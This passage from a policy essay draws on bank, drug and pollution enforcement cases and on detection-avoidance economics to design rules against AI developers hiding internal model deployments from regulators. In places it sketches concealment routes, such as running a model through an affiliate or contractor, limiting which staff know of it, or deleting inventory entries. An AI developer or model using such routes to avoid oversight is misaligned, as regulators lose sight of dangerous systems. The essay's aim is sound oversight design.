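One of those indicators points to a kind of evergreening that is especially hard to detect. Suppose company A cannot repay its bank. In ordinary evergreening, the bank lends A more money. In the indirect version, the bank lends to a healthier company that has the same owners or directors as A. That company passes the money to A, and A repays the bank. The bank's books show one loan repaid on time and another to a sound borrower.

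Kashyap, Mahapatro and Tantri (2022), in *Indirect Evergreening Using Related Parties*, were the first to identify this practice systematically. They could not observe motives, so they looked for loans that fitted the pattern and tested whether those loans behaved as evergreened loans would. According to the paper's 2021 draft, they used India's register of secured company loans from 2006 to 2020 to find cases where a weak bank had lent to a party related to one of its own insolvent borrowers.

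The companies that received these loans passed 57% more money to their troubled relatives than other related companies did. The new loans were 54% more likely to default than other new loans, yet the banks charged interest rates 2.76 percentage points lower than those for similar borrowers. The troubled companies and their relatives both invested less than comparable firms, which makes sense if the money was going straight back to the bank.

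A healthy company might also borrow to save a struggling affiliate without any bank trying to hide a loss, but it would normally go to its own bank. In these cases the money tended to come from the troubled company's weak bank, even when that bank had never lent to the healthy company before. The healthy company's other banks were no more willing than usual to fund a rescue. This evidence is circumstantial, but there is a lot of it, and all of it suggests that weak banks were hiding losses.

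Kashyap and his colleagues then checked whether the RBI's review had detected indirect evergreening. If it had, banks that did more of it should have had larger gaps between their own figures and the RBI's. They found no such relationship, although banks that did more ordinary evergreening did have larger gaps. Banks with small gaps did not have to disclose them, so the test had only 85 annual results and could have missed a weak link. The conclusion held when the researchers filled in the undisclosed gaps with plausible values, and it fits what happened at Yes Bank.

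The inspectors' best method, comparing how different banks treated the same borrower, could not have caught this, because the struggling borrower had repaid its loan and the new loan was to someone else. The Government of India adds that banks had to disclose when they eased a loan's terms, but not when they made a new loan. Inspectors who started from the loans that banks had labelled as restructured were therefore relying on a list the banks had supplied.

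An AI developer could do something similar by moving an undeclared model to an affiliate or contractor and buying back its work as a service. The developer's own inventory would then be accurate, so the supervisor would need to examine the developer's payments to related companies.

### Did the review teach banks to hide better?

The timing suggests that the review mostly missed indirect evergreening rather than pushing banks into it, which makes the case a weaker warning against crackdowns. The loans in the study go back to 2006, nine years before the review began, and the 2021 draft of *Indirect Evergreening Using Related Parties* reports no significant change in the pattern afterwards. A large shift would probably have shown up, but a small one might not have.

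Even so, some banks seem to have switched methods. The same study found that banks mostly used the indirect method for borrowers they had already propped up directly, perhaps because repeating the direct method made it easier to notice. Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the RBI, told bank directors about "a few examples" in which a bank replaced one method of evergreening with another after the regulator pointed out the first (Das 2023, *Governance in Banks*). He also listed other methods, such as two lenders buying each other's troubled loans and a bank using its internal accounts to cover a borrower's repayments.

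Das did not name the banks or say how many there were. His examples show that pointing out a method can lead a bank to change it, but they don't show that the 2015 review made concealment worse across the industry.

The review did have one harmful effect on the banks' incentives. It made them recognise losses without requiring them to raise new capital, which left many with so little that they had a strong reason not to admit further losses. The Government of India cites research by Chopra, Subramanian and Tantri which found that banks with larger gaps cut their lending but protected "zombie" borrowers, whose income did not cover their interest. The banks with the least capital protected these borrowers most.

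The Economic Survey is not a neutral source here. The government that published it owned most of the state-owned banks' shares, and Krishnamurthy Subramanian, then its chief economic adviser, co-wrote the lending study. But the figures on capital support the argument. The government had planned to put about 700 billion rupees into the state-owned banks over four years, but by March 2019 it had put in 2.5 trillion.

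The Survey still recommends such reviews, as long as the banks also have to raise capital. An AI regulator would create an equivalent problem if it made a developer declare 20 internal systems when the developer's safety team could test only five. The developer would then have a reason to leave the next system off the list.

### Stricter supervisors in the United States

India changed its rules, inspections and disclosure requirements at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. The United States offers a better comparison because many of its banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and some state supervisors are more lenient than others.

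Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, used these differences to study whether stricter regulation makes banks' reports more accurate. They measured each state's leniency by comparing its examiners' confidential ratings of banks with federal examiners' ratings of the same banks. They also counted how often banks had to restate, or correct, reports they had already filed. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the data covered commercial banks from 2001 to 2010, and the researchers focused on errors that overstated a bank's capital.

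Banks under stricter state supervisors were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and to report lower income when they did. The effect was stronger at banks with riskier assets and just before a downturn. It became significant in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and weakened after 2008, probably because the lenient supervisors had become stricter too.

A restatement is a supervisor's correction of a false report. These results therefore show that strict supervisors correct more reports, but not that the banks' next reports were more honest when first filed.

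*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to answering that question. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners, and banks reported more bad loans when a federal supervisor was in charge. Borrowers don't default because of which supervisor is in charge, so the difference in bad loans must come mostly from how the banks report them.

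This is the strongest evidence in the section that tougher supervision changes what firms report, because examiners were assigned by schedule rather than in response to suspicion. It also suggests that the candor prompted by a federal examination doesn't last, since a bank's reports differed so much between one supervisor's turn and the next.

Research by John Gallemore, described by Chicago Booth, suggests that regulators held back from acting against riskier banks during the crisis, particularly in states where other banks were also weak. He thinks they understood the banks' condition and saw fewer drawbacks in waiting. An AI regulator could be similarly tempted to wait if it found hidden deployments at several leading developers at once.

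Publishing an enforcement order also makes it more severe. In a 2020 working paper that Chicago Booth summarises, Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy compared banks that received enforcement orders before and after regulators began to disclose them. Banks under published orders improved their capital more, but they also failed nearly nine months sooner. Economic conditions may explain part of this, since the two groups come from different periods. An earlier failure may even have saved money if the bank was going to fail anyway. But the risk of hastening a failure helps explain why supervisors often prefer private letters.

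### The Wells Fargo growth cap

Private letters did not work at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. According to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, discussed roughly 700 employee complaints about the sales incentives with senior managers in 2010 but did not require an investigation.

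In November 2013 the US Federal Reserve reached a private agreement with Wells Fargo that required the bank to fix problems in nine areas. Four months later the Fed rejected the bank's first plan for managing risk, and its examiners were still finding weaknesses in 2017. The Democratic staff also found that until 2017 the bank had a policy that let it misuse legal privilege to hide documents from regulators. Supervisors were therefore dealing with some deliberate concealment as well as poor management.

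The public penalties against Wells Fargo began in September 2016, with fines and settlements of $185 million. A more unusual measure followed in February 2018, when the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap would stay until the company had written acceptable plans for its board and its risk management, put them into practice, and passed an independent review.

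The cap was more credible than a threat to close the bank because it did little harm to customers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank could still accept deposits and make loans. A cap also costs a company more the longer it lasts, since competitors keep growing, so the company cannot pay once and carry on as before. The Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018) reported that Wells Fargo expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in the first year.

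The Federal Reserve's order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first independent review. Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap on the bank's assets until June 2025.

The first year shows why it took so long. In April 2018 Wells Fargo submitted plans that Federal Reserve staff found too incomplete to evaluate. After two extensions, it submitted new ones in October, which the Federal Reserve rejected in March 2019. In the rejection letter, which House Financial Services Committee staff obtained, the Federal Reserve criticized wrong progress indicators and "illogical timeframes". It said that the inaccuracies were individually minor but together weakened the plan's credibility.

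The next day the chief executive, Timothy Sloan, testified to Congress. When the committee's chair asked about the customer compensation plans that two other regulators had required, Sloan answered, "We are in compliance with those plans." The OCC promptly said in a statement that it was still disappointed with the bank's performance. Sloan resigned later that month.

The committee's Democratic staff called this testimony inaccurate and misleading. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans disagreed with the Democrats about almost everything else in the affair, but they also concluded that Sloan's team had given Congress, the public and the bank's own board incomplete and overly optimistic information. Agreement between these rival groups suggests the evidence was fairly clear.

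One of the most severe sanctions in modern American banking did not quickly produce reliable reports. Part of the reason was probably incompetence, since a high penalty does not enable a firm with poor records to report accurately. Both staff reports describe managers who did not know how to build a compliance system and paid consultants to help, and submissions that amounted to "a plan for a plan". The 2018 order also credits the company with reporting some of its problems and cooperating.

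The cap was still useful because it stopped the bank from growing while nobody could rely on its controls. An AI regulator could similarly freeze the amount of computing power a developer uses until the developer's inventory matches its bills. None of the AI laws described earlier expressly provides for such a freeze, but a developer could make a binding commitment to accept one.

### Ranbaxy

The FDA, the American drug regulator, took almost every enforcement step available to it against Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former manager, told the FDA that the company was inventing test data. The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in early 2006 and sent a warning letter that June. In September 2008 it banned imports of more than 30 generic drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second factory, at Dewas. In February 2009 it invoked the Application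 Integrity Policy against Paonta Sahib.

In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, that required it to hire outside experts to check its data. In May 2013, more than seven years after the first inspection, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, some of them for making false statements to the FDA. It agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

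The FDA kept finding problems at other factories. In September 2013 it banned imports from Ranbaxy's plant at Mohali, where inspectors had found poor quality controls in late 2012. In January 2014, eight months after the guilty plea, inspectors made their surprise visit to the plant at Toansa, which made active ingredients. They found that staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results, and had not reported the failures. Within two weeks, the FDA barred the plant from supplying the American market.

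Mohali is weak evidence that the penalties had no effect on Ranbaxy, because those inspections took place before the guilty plea. The FDA was also watching Ranbaxy more closely than its competitors, so it was bound to find more. The violations at Toansa are harder to excuse. Staff at this major plant were still discarding bad results when every manager in the company must have known that Ranbaxy had been penalized for false data.

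One possible reason is that the FDA applied its early sanctions to particular factories. In November 2011, while the bans on Paonta Sahib and Dewas were in force, the FDA let Ranbaxy sell a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, then one of the world's best-selling medicines, because it would make the drug in New Jersey. This was fair to a factory with no known problems, but it meant that senior managers could have two factories banned and still launch their most important product. An AI regulator that restricts only the model it has discovered may have equally little effect on a developer that can still release its next model on schedule.

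Sun Pharmaceutical bought Ranbaxy in 2015, and the FDA lifted the ban on Mohali in 2017. In 2023 the FDA told Sun to correct new manufacturing problems at the plant before releasing more batches to the United States. A new owner, new managers and ten years of outside supervision had not fully solved the problem, although poor manufacturing is a different failing from false data.

### Bans with exceptions

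An import ban is one of the strongest actions the FDA can take against a foreign factory, but the agency often makes exceptions to avoid shortages. Its 2008 ban on imports from Ranbaxy's factories exempted ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral drug, because Ranbaxy was the only company supplying them to the United States. When the FDA banned imports from Sun's factory at Halol in December 2022, it exempted 14 products. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from such bans since 2013.

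The most troubling example is a factory in Sanand owned by Intas, another Indian company. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found bags of torn-up records there and learned that an employee had poured acid on some documents. Destroying records is about the clearest sign of deliberate concealment an inspector is likely to see. But the factory made roughly half of the American supply of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Intas stopped production to deal with the problems, and within months American hospitals were rationing cisplatin. When the FDA imposed an import ban in 2023, it exempted cisplatin and several other cancer drugs.

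Each of these decisions is defensible, because a patient with cancer is usually better off with a drug of doubtful quality than with none. The FDA can also reduce the danger by requiring independent tests of each batch. But a company that supplies half the market for an essential drug can tell from these decisions that the regulator probably won't carry out its most serious threat, whatever the inspectors find.

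The same limit will apply to AI models that hospitals, banks or governments depend on. It should matter less for purely internal hidden deployments. No customer relies directly on a model that only the developer's staff can use, so a regulator can order the developer to stop using it without causing a shortage. If the developer objects that its public products would stop working without the internal model, it is admitting that the model was important enough to declare.

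### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main response | How long it took | What the firms reported later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian banks | Comparison across banks and forced publication | About two years from the review to the first published gaps | Smaller gaps, but indirect evergreening continued |
| Yes Bank | Published gaps and a new chief executive | About three years from the first published gap to the rescue | One clean year, then another large gap |
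| American banks under strict supervisors | Examinations and forced corrections | Part of normal supervision | More bad loans, at least while the strict supervisor was in charge |
| Wells Fargo | Growth cap | Over four years after the first private agreement | Two inadequate plans in the first year |
| Ranbaxy | Import bans and a guilty plea | Two years from the warning letter to the first ban, and nearly seven to the plea | More false data at another factory |

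Reports improved most clearly where supervisors could check them against something the firm did not control, such as another bank's view of the same borrower. The large penalties came years later and have a poorer record, but regulators used them on firms that had already ignored milder measures. Such firms would probably have done poorly whatever the regulator did. The record therefore does not show that large penalties make firms less honest, and Wells Fargo and Ranbaxy might have behaved worse without them.

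Confidentiality also distorts the comparison, so gentle measures may work more often than the famous cases suggest. If a bank receives a private letter, fixes the problem and never offends again, nobody outside the bank and its supervisor hears about it. The public knows about the failed letters to Wells Fargo mainly because Congress demanded them.

The table also includes only concealment that someone eventually discovered, which can make a harmful penalty look successful. Suppose a regulator penalises 100 firms for hiding systems, after which 60 become honest and 40 keep hiding them. If the next round of audits has a 30% chance of catching each of the 40, the regulator will catch 12 and may conclude that the other 88 firms have reformed. Now suppose the 40 respond to the penalty by hiding their systems more carefully, and the chance of catching each one falls to 10%. The regulator will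 catch only four and may conclude that 96 have reformed, although the same 40 firms are still hiding systems.

The American study of alternating supervisors avoids much of this difficulty, because a timetable determined which banks got the stricter examiner and when. AI regulators could produce similar evidence cheaply by rotating inspection teams among developers on a fixed schedule. If a developer's inventory grew whenever a particular team was due, that would suggest the developer was reporting less to the other teams and that those teams were less strict.

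## Keeping penalties from driving concealment deeper

The bank and drug cases don't settle whether heavy penalties make firms hide more carefully, because nobody could count what the regulators missed. Economists have instead worked out what a firm would do if it could pay to lower its chance of getting caught, which they call detection avoidance. An AI developer might do this by running a model on a contractor's servers, or by telling only a few staff that the model exists.

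### Why a higher fine can be wasteful

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that fines should be as high as possible wherever catching offenders is expensive. As Dechenaux and Samuel (2016) summarise his reasoning in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, a rare large fine deters offenders who care only about their average loss as much as a frequent small one does. A regulator can therefore save money by raising the fine and inspecting less often, without weakening deterrence.

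Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of getting caught. When the fine goes up, they spend more on hiding. A fine only moves money from the offender to the state, but money spent on hiding is a loss to society as a whole. Malik therefore concluded that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one.

Take an invented developer that has decided not to declare a model. It chooses the amount *h* to spend on hiding the model so as to minimise its expected cost:

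expected cost = *p*(*h*) × *F* + *h*

Here *F* is the fine, and *p*(*h*) is the chance that an audit finds the model after the developer has spent *h*. All amounts are in millions of euros. A fine of 300 is the most the Commission could impose under Article 101 on a model provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

| Spending on hiding | Chance of discovery | Expected cost if the fine is 100 | Expected cost if the fine is 300 |
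|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30 | 90 |
| 8 | 10% | 18 | 38 |
| 20 | 4% | 24 | 32 |

The developer would not hide the model if the fine were below 40. With a fine of 100, it spends 8 on hiding, for a total of 18. Once the fine passes 200, it switches to the most expensive method, and with a fine of 300 it spends 20 on hiding, for a total of 32.

The higher fine does deter some firms. A developer that expected to gain 25 by keeping quiet would do so under a fine of 100 but not under a fine of 300. A developer that expected to gain 50 would keep quiet under either fine, and the higher one would mainly lead it to hide the model better. Its expected costs would rise by 14, of which 12 would be spending on concealment and only 2 expected fines.

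The regulator's audits also become less informative. Under the earlier formula for systems still hidden, a regulator that expected 0.5 hidden systems at a firm would lower that estimate to 0.27 after a clean audit with a 30% detection probability, but only to 0.46 if the detection probability were 4%. Tripling fines may therefore leave a regulator unable to learn much from a clean audit.

Higher fines can even make the offence itself worse. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) models cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to overcharge customers. Any member can inform on the others in return for a smaller fine. If the fine goes up by the same amount for every level of overcharge, staying in the cartel becomes less attractive, so members spend more on secrecy to hold it together. This makes them less likely to get caught, so a bigger overcharge becomes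 profitable. But if the fine rises more steeply with the overcharge, they overcharge less.

This unwelcome result occurs only when informants are rewarded. Without a reward, higher fines always reduce the overcharge in the model. The effect is also weaker if companies can keep their illegal profits after detection, as a developer usually keeps the head start it gained from a hidden AI model. Still, the result is a good reason to base the fine for an undeclared model on what that model can do. If the fine is the same for every model, a developer that has already set up a way to hide one may as well use it for the most dangerous one.

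### When the maximum fine is still best

Malik's result does not mean that lower fines are always better. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found that the maximum fine is still the best choice whenever offenders' hiding responds more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. A higher fine encourages hiding, but it also lets the regulator inspect less often, which reduces what offenders gain by hiding.

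For example, suppose the invented developer's regulator triples the fine from 100 to 300 and cuts its audits by two-thirds, so that every chance of discovery in the table falls to a third of its original value. The developer's three possible costs remain 30, 18 and 24. It still spends 8 on hiding, and the regulator has saved two-thirds of its audit budget.

That trade would suit a regulator that wanted only to deter, but an AI regulator also needs to find dangerous models while firms are using them. An audit now has a 3.3% chance of finding the hidden model instead of 10%. Langlais's argument is therefore weaker for AI than for an offence like speeding, where the police gain little from discovering it a month later. Langlais also notes that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests even while offenders commit more crimes, which should worry anyone who measures enforcement by arrests.

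*Too much or not enough crimes?* (Langlais, 2007) considers offenders who protect their illegal gains from confiscation instead of hiding the offence. In that case too, a fine below the maximum is never the best choice. These results evidently depend heavily on the type of hiding.

The type of inspection also affects whether penalties encourage concealment. In Dechenaux and Samuel's model, the regulator chooses how often to inspect, how intensively, and whether to give notice. The best fine is always the maximum if inspections are a surprise, but it may be lower if the regulator announces them. A firm with eight weeks' notice can use that time to hide violations, and a bigger fine gives it more reason to. This is some support for combining high fines with unannounced inspections.

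### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

Raising the fine from 100 to 300 also lets the regulator penalize a developer that reports its model more heavily without making silence the better choice. Silence now costs the developer 32, so it would rather report for any penalty below 32. With a fine of 100, that limit was 18.

If the regulator sets the penalty for reporting at 30, the developer reports, pays 30 for certain and spends nothing on hiding. Its total cost is only 2 lower than before, so the rules deter almost as many firms from omitting a model in the first place. The regulator is also sure to learn about the model, whereas an audit would have had a 4% chance of finding it.

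Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, made the general case for lower penalties for people who report themselves. The authorities do not have to search for these people, who exchange an uncertain punishment for a certain one. The lower penalty does not weaken deterrence if it is equivalent to the uncertain punishment for staying silent.

Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, found that the case for self-reporting is stronger when the analysis includes violators' efforts to hide. Firms that report do not spend money on avoidance, and the government can sometimes achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement. This answers much of Malik's objection, because a high fine does little harm if the firms that would have hidden report themselves instead.

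The discount has to be available before firms start hiding models. At the start, a developer expects hiding to cost 32: 20 to hide the model, plus 12 in expected penalties (4% of 300). A reduced penalty of 30 would therefore persuade it to report. Once it has spent the 20, staying silent costs only the expected 12, so it will no longer accept the offer. A regulator that wants firms to report models they have hidden for years must either offer a much larger discount or make discovery more likely.

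Even a well-designed discount will not persuade every developer to report. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, considered violators who differ in how likely they are to get caught. Under the best scheme, those at high risk report and the rest stay silent. If auditors had only a 2% chance of finding another developer's model, even when that developer spent nothing on hiding it, the expected penalty for silence would be 6, so the developer would not pay 30 to report. The reports a regulator receives will therefore come mostly from firms it had a fair chance of catching anyway, and a large number of reports is weak evidence of how many well-hidden models remain.

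### What happened when American plants could report themselves

The best evidence on such offers comes from pollution law. In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy, which waives the punitive part of a fine for plants that find, report and correct their own violations. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions for the full waiver. A plant must report within 21 days of discovering the violation, usually correct it within 60 days, and come forward before the EPA announces an inspection. It still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so that plants can't profit from violating first and reporting later.

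Toffel and Short (2007) report in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. They also describe their earlier study, which found that plants were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or after the EPA had targeted them in a "compliance incentive program", which warns an industry that more inspections are coming. Stafford similarly found, in data on hazardous waste, that frequently inspected plants were more likely to disclose.

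*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure, and concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage it. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used it but whose violations came to light in the same period. The comparison group probably explains much of the null result. Companies whose violations come to light have usually been inspected, so the group had unusually high exposure to inspections. Firms that had not been inspected and had disclosed nothing would have been a better comparison group.

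On balance, the evidence suggests that firms report violations when they expect to get caught, so an AI regulator that offers lower penalties for self-reporting but inspects no one should expect few reports.

Toffel and Short also asked whether plants that disclose behave better afterwards, and their answer changed somewhat between versions of the paper. The 2007 version, on air pollution, found that disclosing plants had better compliance records afterwards and that regulators inspected them less. The next version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), measured abnormal events that released toxic pollution. These declined on average among plants that committed to police themselves, but the paper found evidence of improvement only among those with clean past records. The published version (2011), which has the same title, concludes that disclosers improved both their compliance and their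 environmental performance, and that regulators were right to inspect them less.

Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since a plant with a new and more careful manager might both report old violations and commit fewer new ones. That matters little to a regulator who only wants to predict which plants will comply. The 2008 finding matters more, because a developer with a hidden deployment already has a poor record, and disclosure did not predict improvement among plants with poor records. Larkfield's offer to report other missing models is worth accepting for the information, but it is weak evidence that Larkfield has reformed.

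Disclosing can also reduce later scrutiny, which a dishonest firm could exploit. Stafford found that plants that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected later, and that the effect was larger for plants with poor records. Toffel and Short's 2007 version found the opposite, with the largest drop in scrutiny for plants with strong records. The two studies cover different laws, which may explain the difference. If Stafford's pattern applied to AI, the developers with the most to hide would also gain the most from timely disclosure.

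### Most of what firms reported was minor

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined every case filed under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999 and compared the violations that firms had disclosed with those that regulators had detected. Stafford reports that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and that the typical one was relatively minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico speculated that some firms were disclosing minor violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract regulators from other problems. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2008), the EPA said that year that many self-reported violations had been minor paperwork problems, though a few serious cases had led to multimillion-dollar fines.

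A more innocent explanation is that firms with serious violations may have decided the offer was not worth taking. The EPA does not waive the part of the fine that reflects what a firm gained, so the discount is worth least for the most profitable violations. Paperwork errors are also easy to find in an internal audit.

An AI regulator can't dismiss reporting violations as minor, because leaving a model off an inventory is a reporting violation. But like the EPA, it could easily receive trivial disclosures. A developer could declare 20 forgotten note-taking tools and get credit for candour while leaving out its most capable research agent.

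### Moving to methods that are harder to check

Firms can also respond to enforcement by changing how they evade it, as some Indian banks did when they turned to indirect evergreening. The clearest measurement of this comes from *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008), a study of a Philippine customs programme in which private inspectors checked goods from nine Asian countries and territories before they left for the Philippines. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers avoided duty by splitting large shipments into small ones or understating their value. In 1990 the government lowered the exemption limit without warning, to $2,500 in May and $500 in November.

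Imports from the rest of the world needed no inspection, which gave Yang a comparison group. Relative to those imports, the crackdown cut the share of goods from the nine places that arrived in the shipments it targeted, those worth $500 to $5,000, by 1.7 percentage points. But the share going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials duty-free and without inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

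Some of this may have been legal, since a manufacturer that really moved into a zone no longer owed the duty. However, the shift was larger for goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, which suggests that importers were mainly trying to avoid duty and not just the inconvenience of inspection. Yang argues that a zone cost a lot to start using but little to keep using, so only importers with large sums at stake paid the initial cost, and they could then evade duty more cheaply than before.

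An AI developer that sets up an affiliate to run one hidden model could add a second with little extra effort. Developers with the most valuable models to hide are the most likely to do this, so a supervisor who blocks one method of hiding should look for the next one at the largest firms first.

Tax officials in Ecuador met a similar response in companies' paperwork. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority sent to companies in 2011 and 2012. The authority told each company that other sources, such as its customers' filings, indicated more revenue than it had declared, and asked for a corrected return. Only 10% to 20% of the companies sent one.

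Those that did usually reported more revenue, but they also reported 96 cents in new costs for every dollar of added revenue. A company that admitted to another $100,000 of sales would typically have added only $4,000 to its taxable profit. Companies most often listed the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which officials could not easily verify. Some of those costs may have been real, because a company that hides sales may also leave out genuine expenses to keep its accounts plausible. But it is hard to believe that genuine unreported expenses would match unreported sales so closely, whatever the size of the gap.

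The content of the notices also mattered. In the later rounds the authority included its own figure for the company's revenue, and 36% of the companies that amended their returns declared exactly that amount. On average, these companies declared an extra 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. In the first round, when the authority did not reveal its figure, they declared only 36 cents. The rounds covered different companies and tax years, so this was not an experiment, but the difference is large.

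When a supervisor names a discrepancy, the company tends to correct that discrepancy and little else. If a supervisor tells Larkfield that a cloud bill shows 500 unexplained hours of computing, Larkfield can point to a system that accounts for 500 hours. If the supervisor asks Larkfield to explain any gaps it can find before mentioning the bill, the supervisor can also test Larkfield's candour by comparing its answer with the bill.

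In both studies, the authorities improved their checks on one kind of evasion and left others unchecked, so the results show that firms switch to unchecked kinds when enforcement is uneven. Neither study measured the effect of larger fines, so they don't show that severe punishment makes firms hide. Both also come from countries where enforcement was fairly weak. Malik's effect remains mainly a theoretical prediction, though a plausible one, and it should make a regulator careful in designing penalties more than reluctant to impose them.

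### Punish hiding separately

Four rules follow from the theory and the evidence. None has had a trial in AI regulation, and each has a serious drawback.

A regulator should set one penalty for failing to declare a system and a larger one for acting to hide it. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, argued for this approach because hiding is always wasteful, even when the offence might not be. If investigators can easily tell whether an offender hid something, the law can always do better by punishing offenders who hide more heavily than those who don't.

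If the invented developer faces a fine of 100 for an undeclared model, or 260 if it also hid the model, leaving the model in plain view still costs 30 on average. Including expected fines, the cheaper method of hiding now costs 34 and the more expensive one 30.4, so the developer does best not to hide the model, and auditors keep their 30% chance of finding it. If the regulator instead charged 260 for every undeclared model, hidden or not, the developer would spend 20 on hiding and the chance would fall to 4%. The developer's expected cost would be almost the same under both rules, 30 and 30.4, so they would deter about equally well, but the separate penalty for hiding gives the regulator a much better chance of finding the model.

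Investigators will not always recognise hiding, which weakens the penalty for it. If they recognise it only half the time, the developer's average fine for a hidden model falls to 180, and hiding is the cheaper choice again. The penalty for hiding would have to rise to about 420 to restore the original effect. The penalty could also lead a developer to spend money on making its concealment look innocent. Sanchirico (2006) noted in *Detection Avoidance* that corporate scandals had revived interest in punishing obstruction and perjury, but that theories of law enforcement still largely ignored what offenders do to avoid detection.

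Stanley partly anticipated this problem. For tools with legitimate uses, such as encryption, he recommended leaving the tools alone and raising the fine only when someone uses them to conceal a crime. An AI regulator could reserve the larger penalty for acts aimed at the regulator, such as deleting an entry from a draft inventory or giving a false answer to a direct question. Code names and restricted access alone would not trigger it. This narrower rule will miss some concealment, but it won't give honest developers a reason to weaken their models' security.

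### Offer a short amnesty, then search

An amnesty can persuade firms that have already hidden something to report it, provided they believe that a search will follow. The developer that has spent 20 on hiding its model will report only if the penalty is below 12. If it expects a search with a 15% chance of finding the model, staying silent costs it 45 on average, so it would accept a penalty of 30. A credible search therefore lets the regulator charge a substantial penalty and still receive reports.

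As part of its compliance incentive programmes, the EPA sent small steel mills a letter, quoted by Toffel and Short, urging them to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections". An AI regulator could send every developer a similar letter after it finds the first hidden deployment at one of them, with a deadline of about 21 days, like the EPA's. In the same letter, it should order firms to preserve their records, because a dishonest firm could otherwise use that time to delete them.

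Amnesties weaken deterrence if firms come to expect them. A developer that expects another amnesty next year, with a penalty of 10, can omit a model now and plan to pay the 10, which is less than a third of the 32 that silence would otherwise cost under a fine of 300. The regulator can limit this by offering only one amnesty per new rule. It could also copy the EPA and make firms give up whatever they gained from the omission, but this brings back the problem Pfaff and Sanchirico identified. The firms with the most valuable hidden models would owe the most and have the least reason to come forward.

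An amnesty may be worse than none if the regulator doesn't follow it with a search for undisclosed systems. Developers would learn that the threat of being found was empty and would take the next one less seriously. A regulator should therefore limit the amnesty to a kind of system it has enough inspectors to look for, such as internal coding agents, and carry out the search once the amnesty ends.

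### Give credit only for new information

The penalty discount should depend on telling the regulator something it did not already know. Otherwise a firm can wait until discovery is certain and then confess. Under the EPA's policy, a plant gets no discount once the agency has announced an inspection or somebody has given notice of a lawsuit. An AI regulator could also scale the discount to the importance of the system, so that firms can't earn goodwill by disclosing trivial omissions. Disclosing 20 note-taking tools would then earn a smaller discount than disclosing one research agent.

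The drawback is that a firm does not know what the regulator knows. Suppose a developer's managers discover an undeclared model and report it in good faith, unaware that an employee told the regulator about it last week. If they get no credit, other developers will see that they can't count on credit for coming forward, which removes the certainty that Kaplow and Shavell valued. A better test may be whether the firm had any reason to think the regulator was already looking. This would occasionally reward a firm for reporting something the regulator already knew, but that seems acceptable to keep the offer of credit believable.

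Under one of the EPA's conditions, a plant gets no credit for reporting a violation that it found through a process the law required. This condition would work badly in AI regulation. Developers that must keep an inventory will find many of their omissions while updating it, so the condition would deny credit to the firms that took the duty seriously.

### Protect staff who report

Elaborate hiding usually needs several people, and any of them can report it. Suppose the developer's cheaper method of hiding involves two employees and the expensive one involves five, and that good legal protection gives each employee an independent 2% chance of telling the regulator. The chance of discovery rises from 10% to about 14% for the cheaper method, and from 4% to about 13% for the expensive one. With a fine of 300, the expensive method now costs the developer an expected total of 60, and the cheaper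 one 49. The developer would therefore choose the cheaper method if it hid the deployment, but would rather report it if the penalty for doing so were below 49, up from 32.

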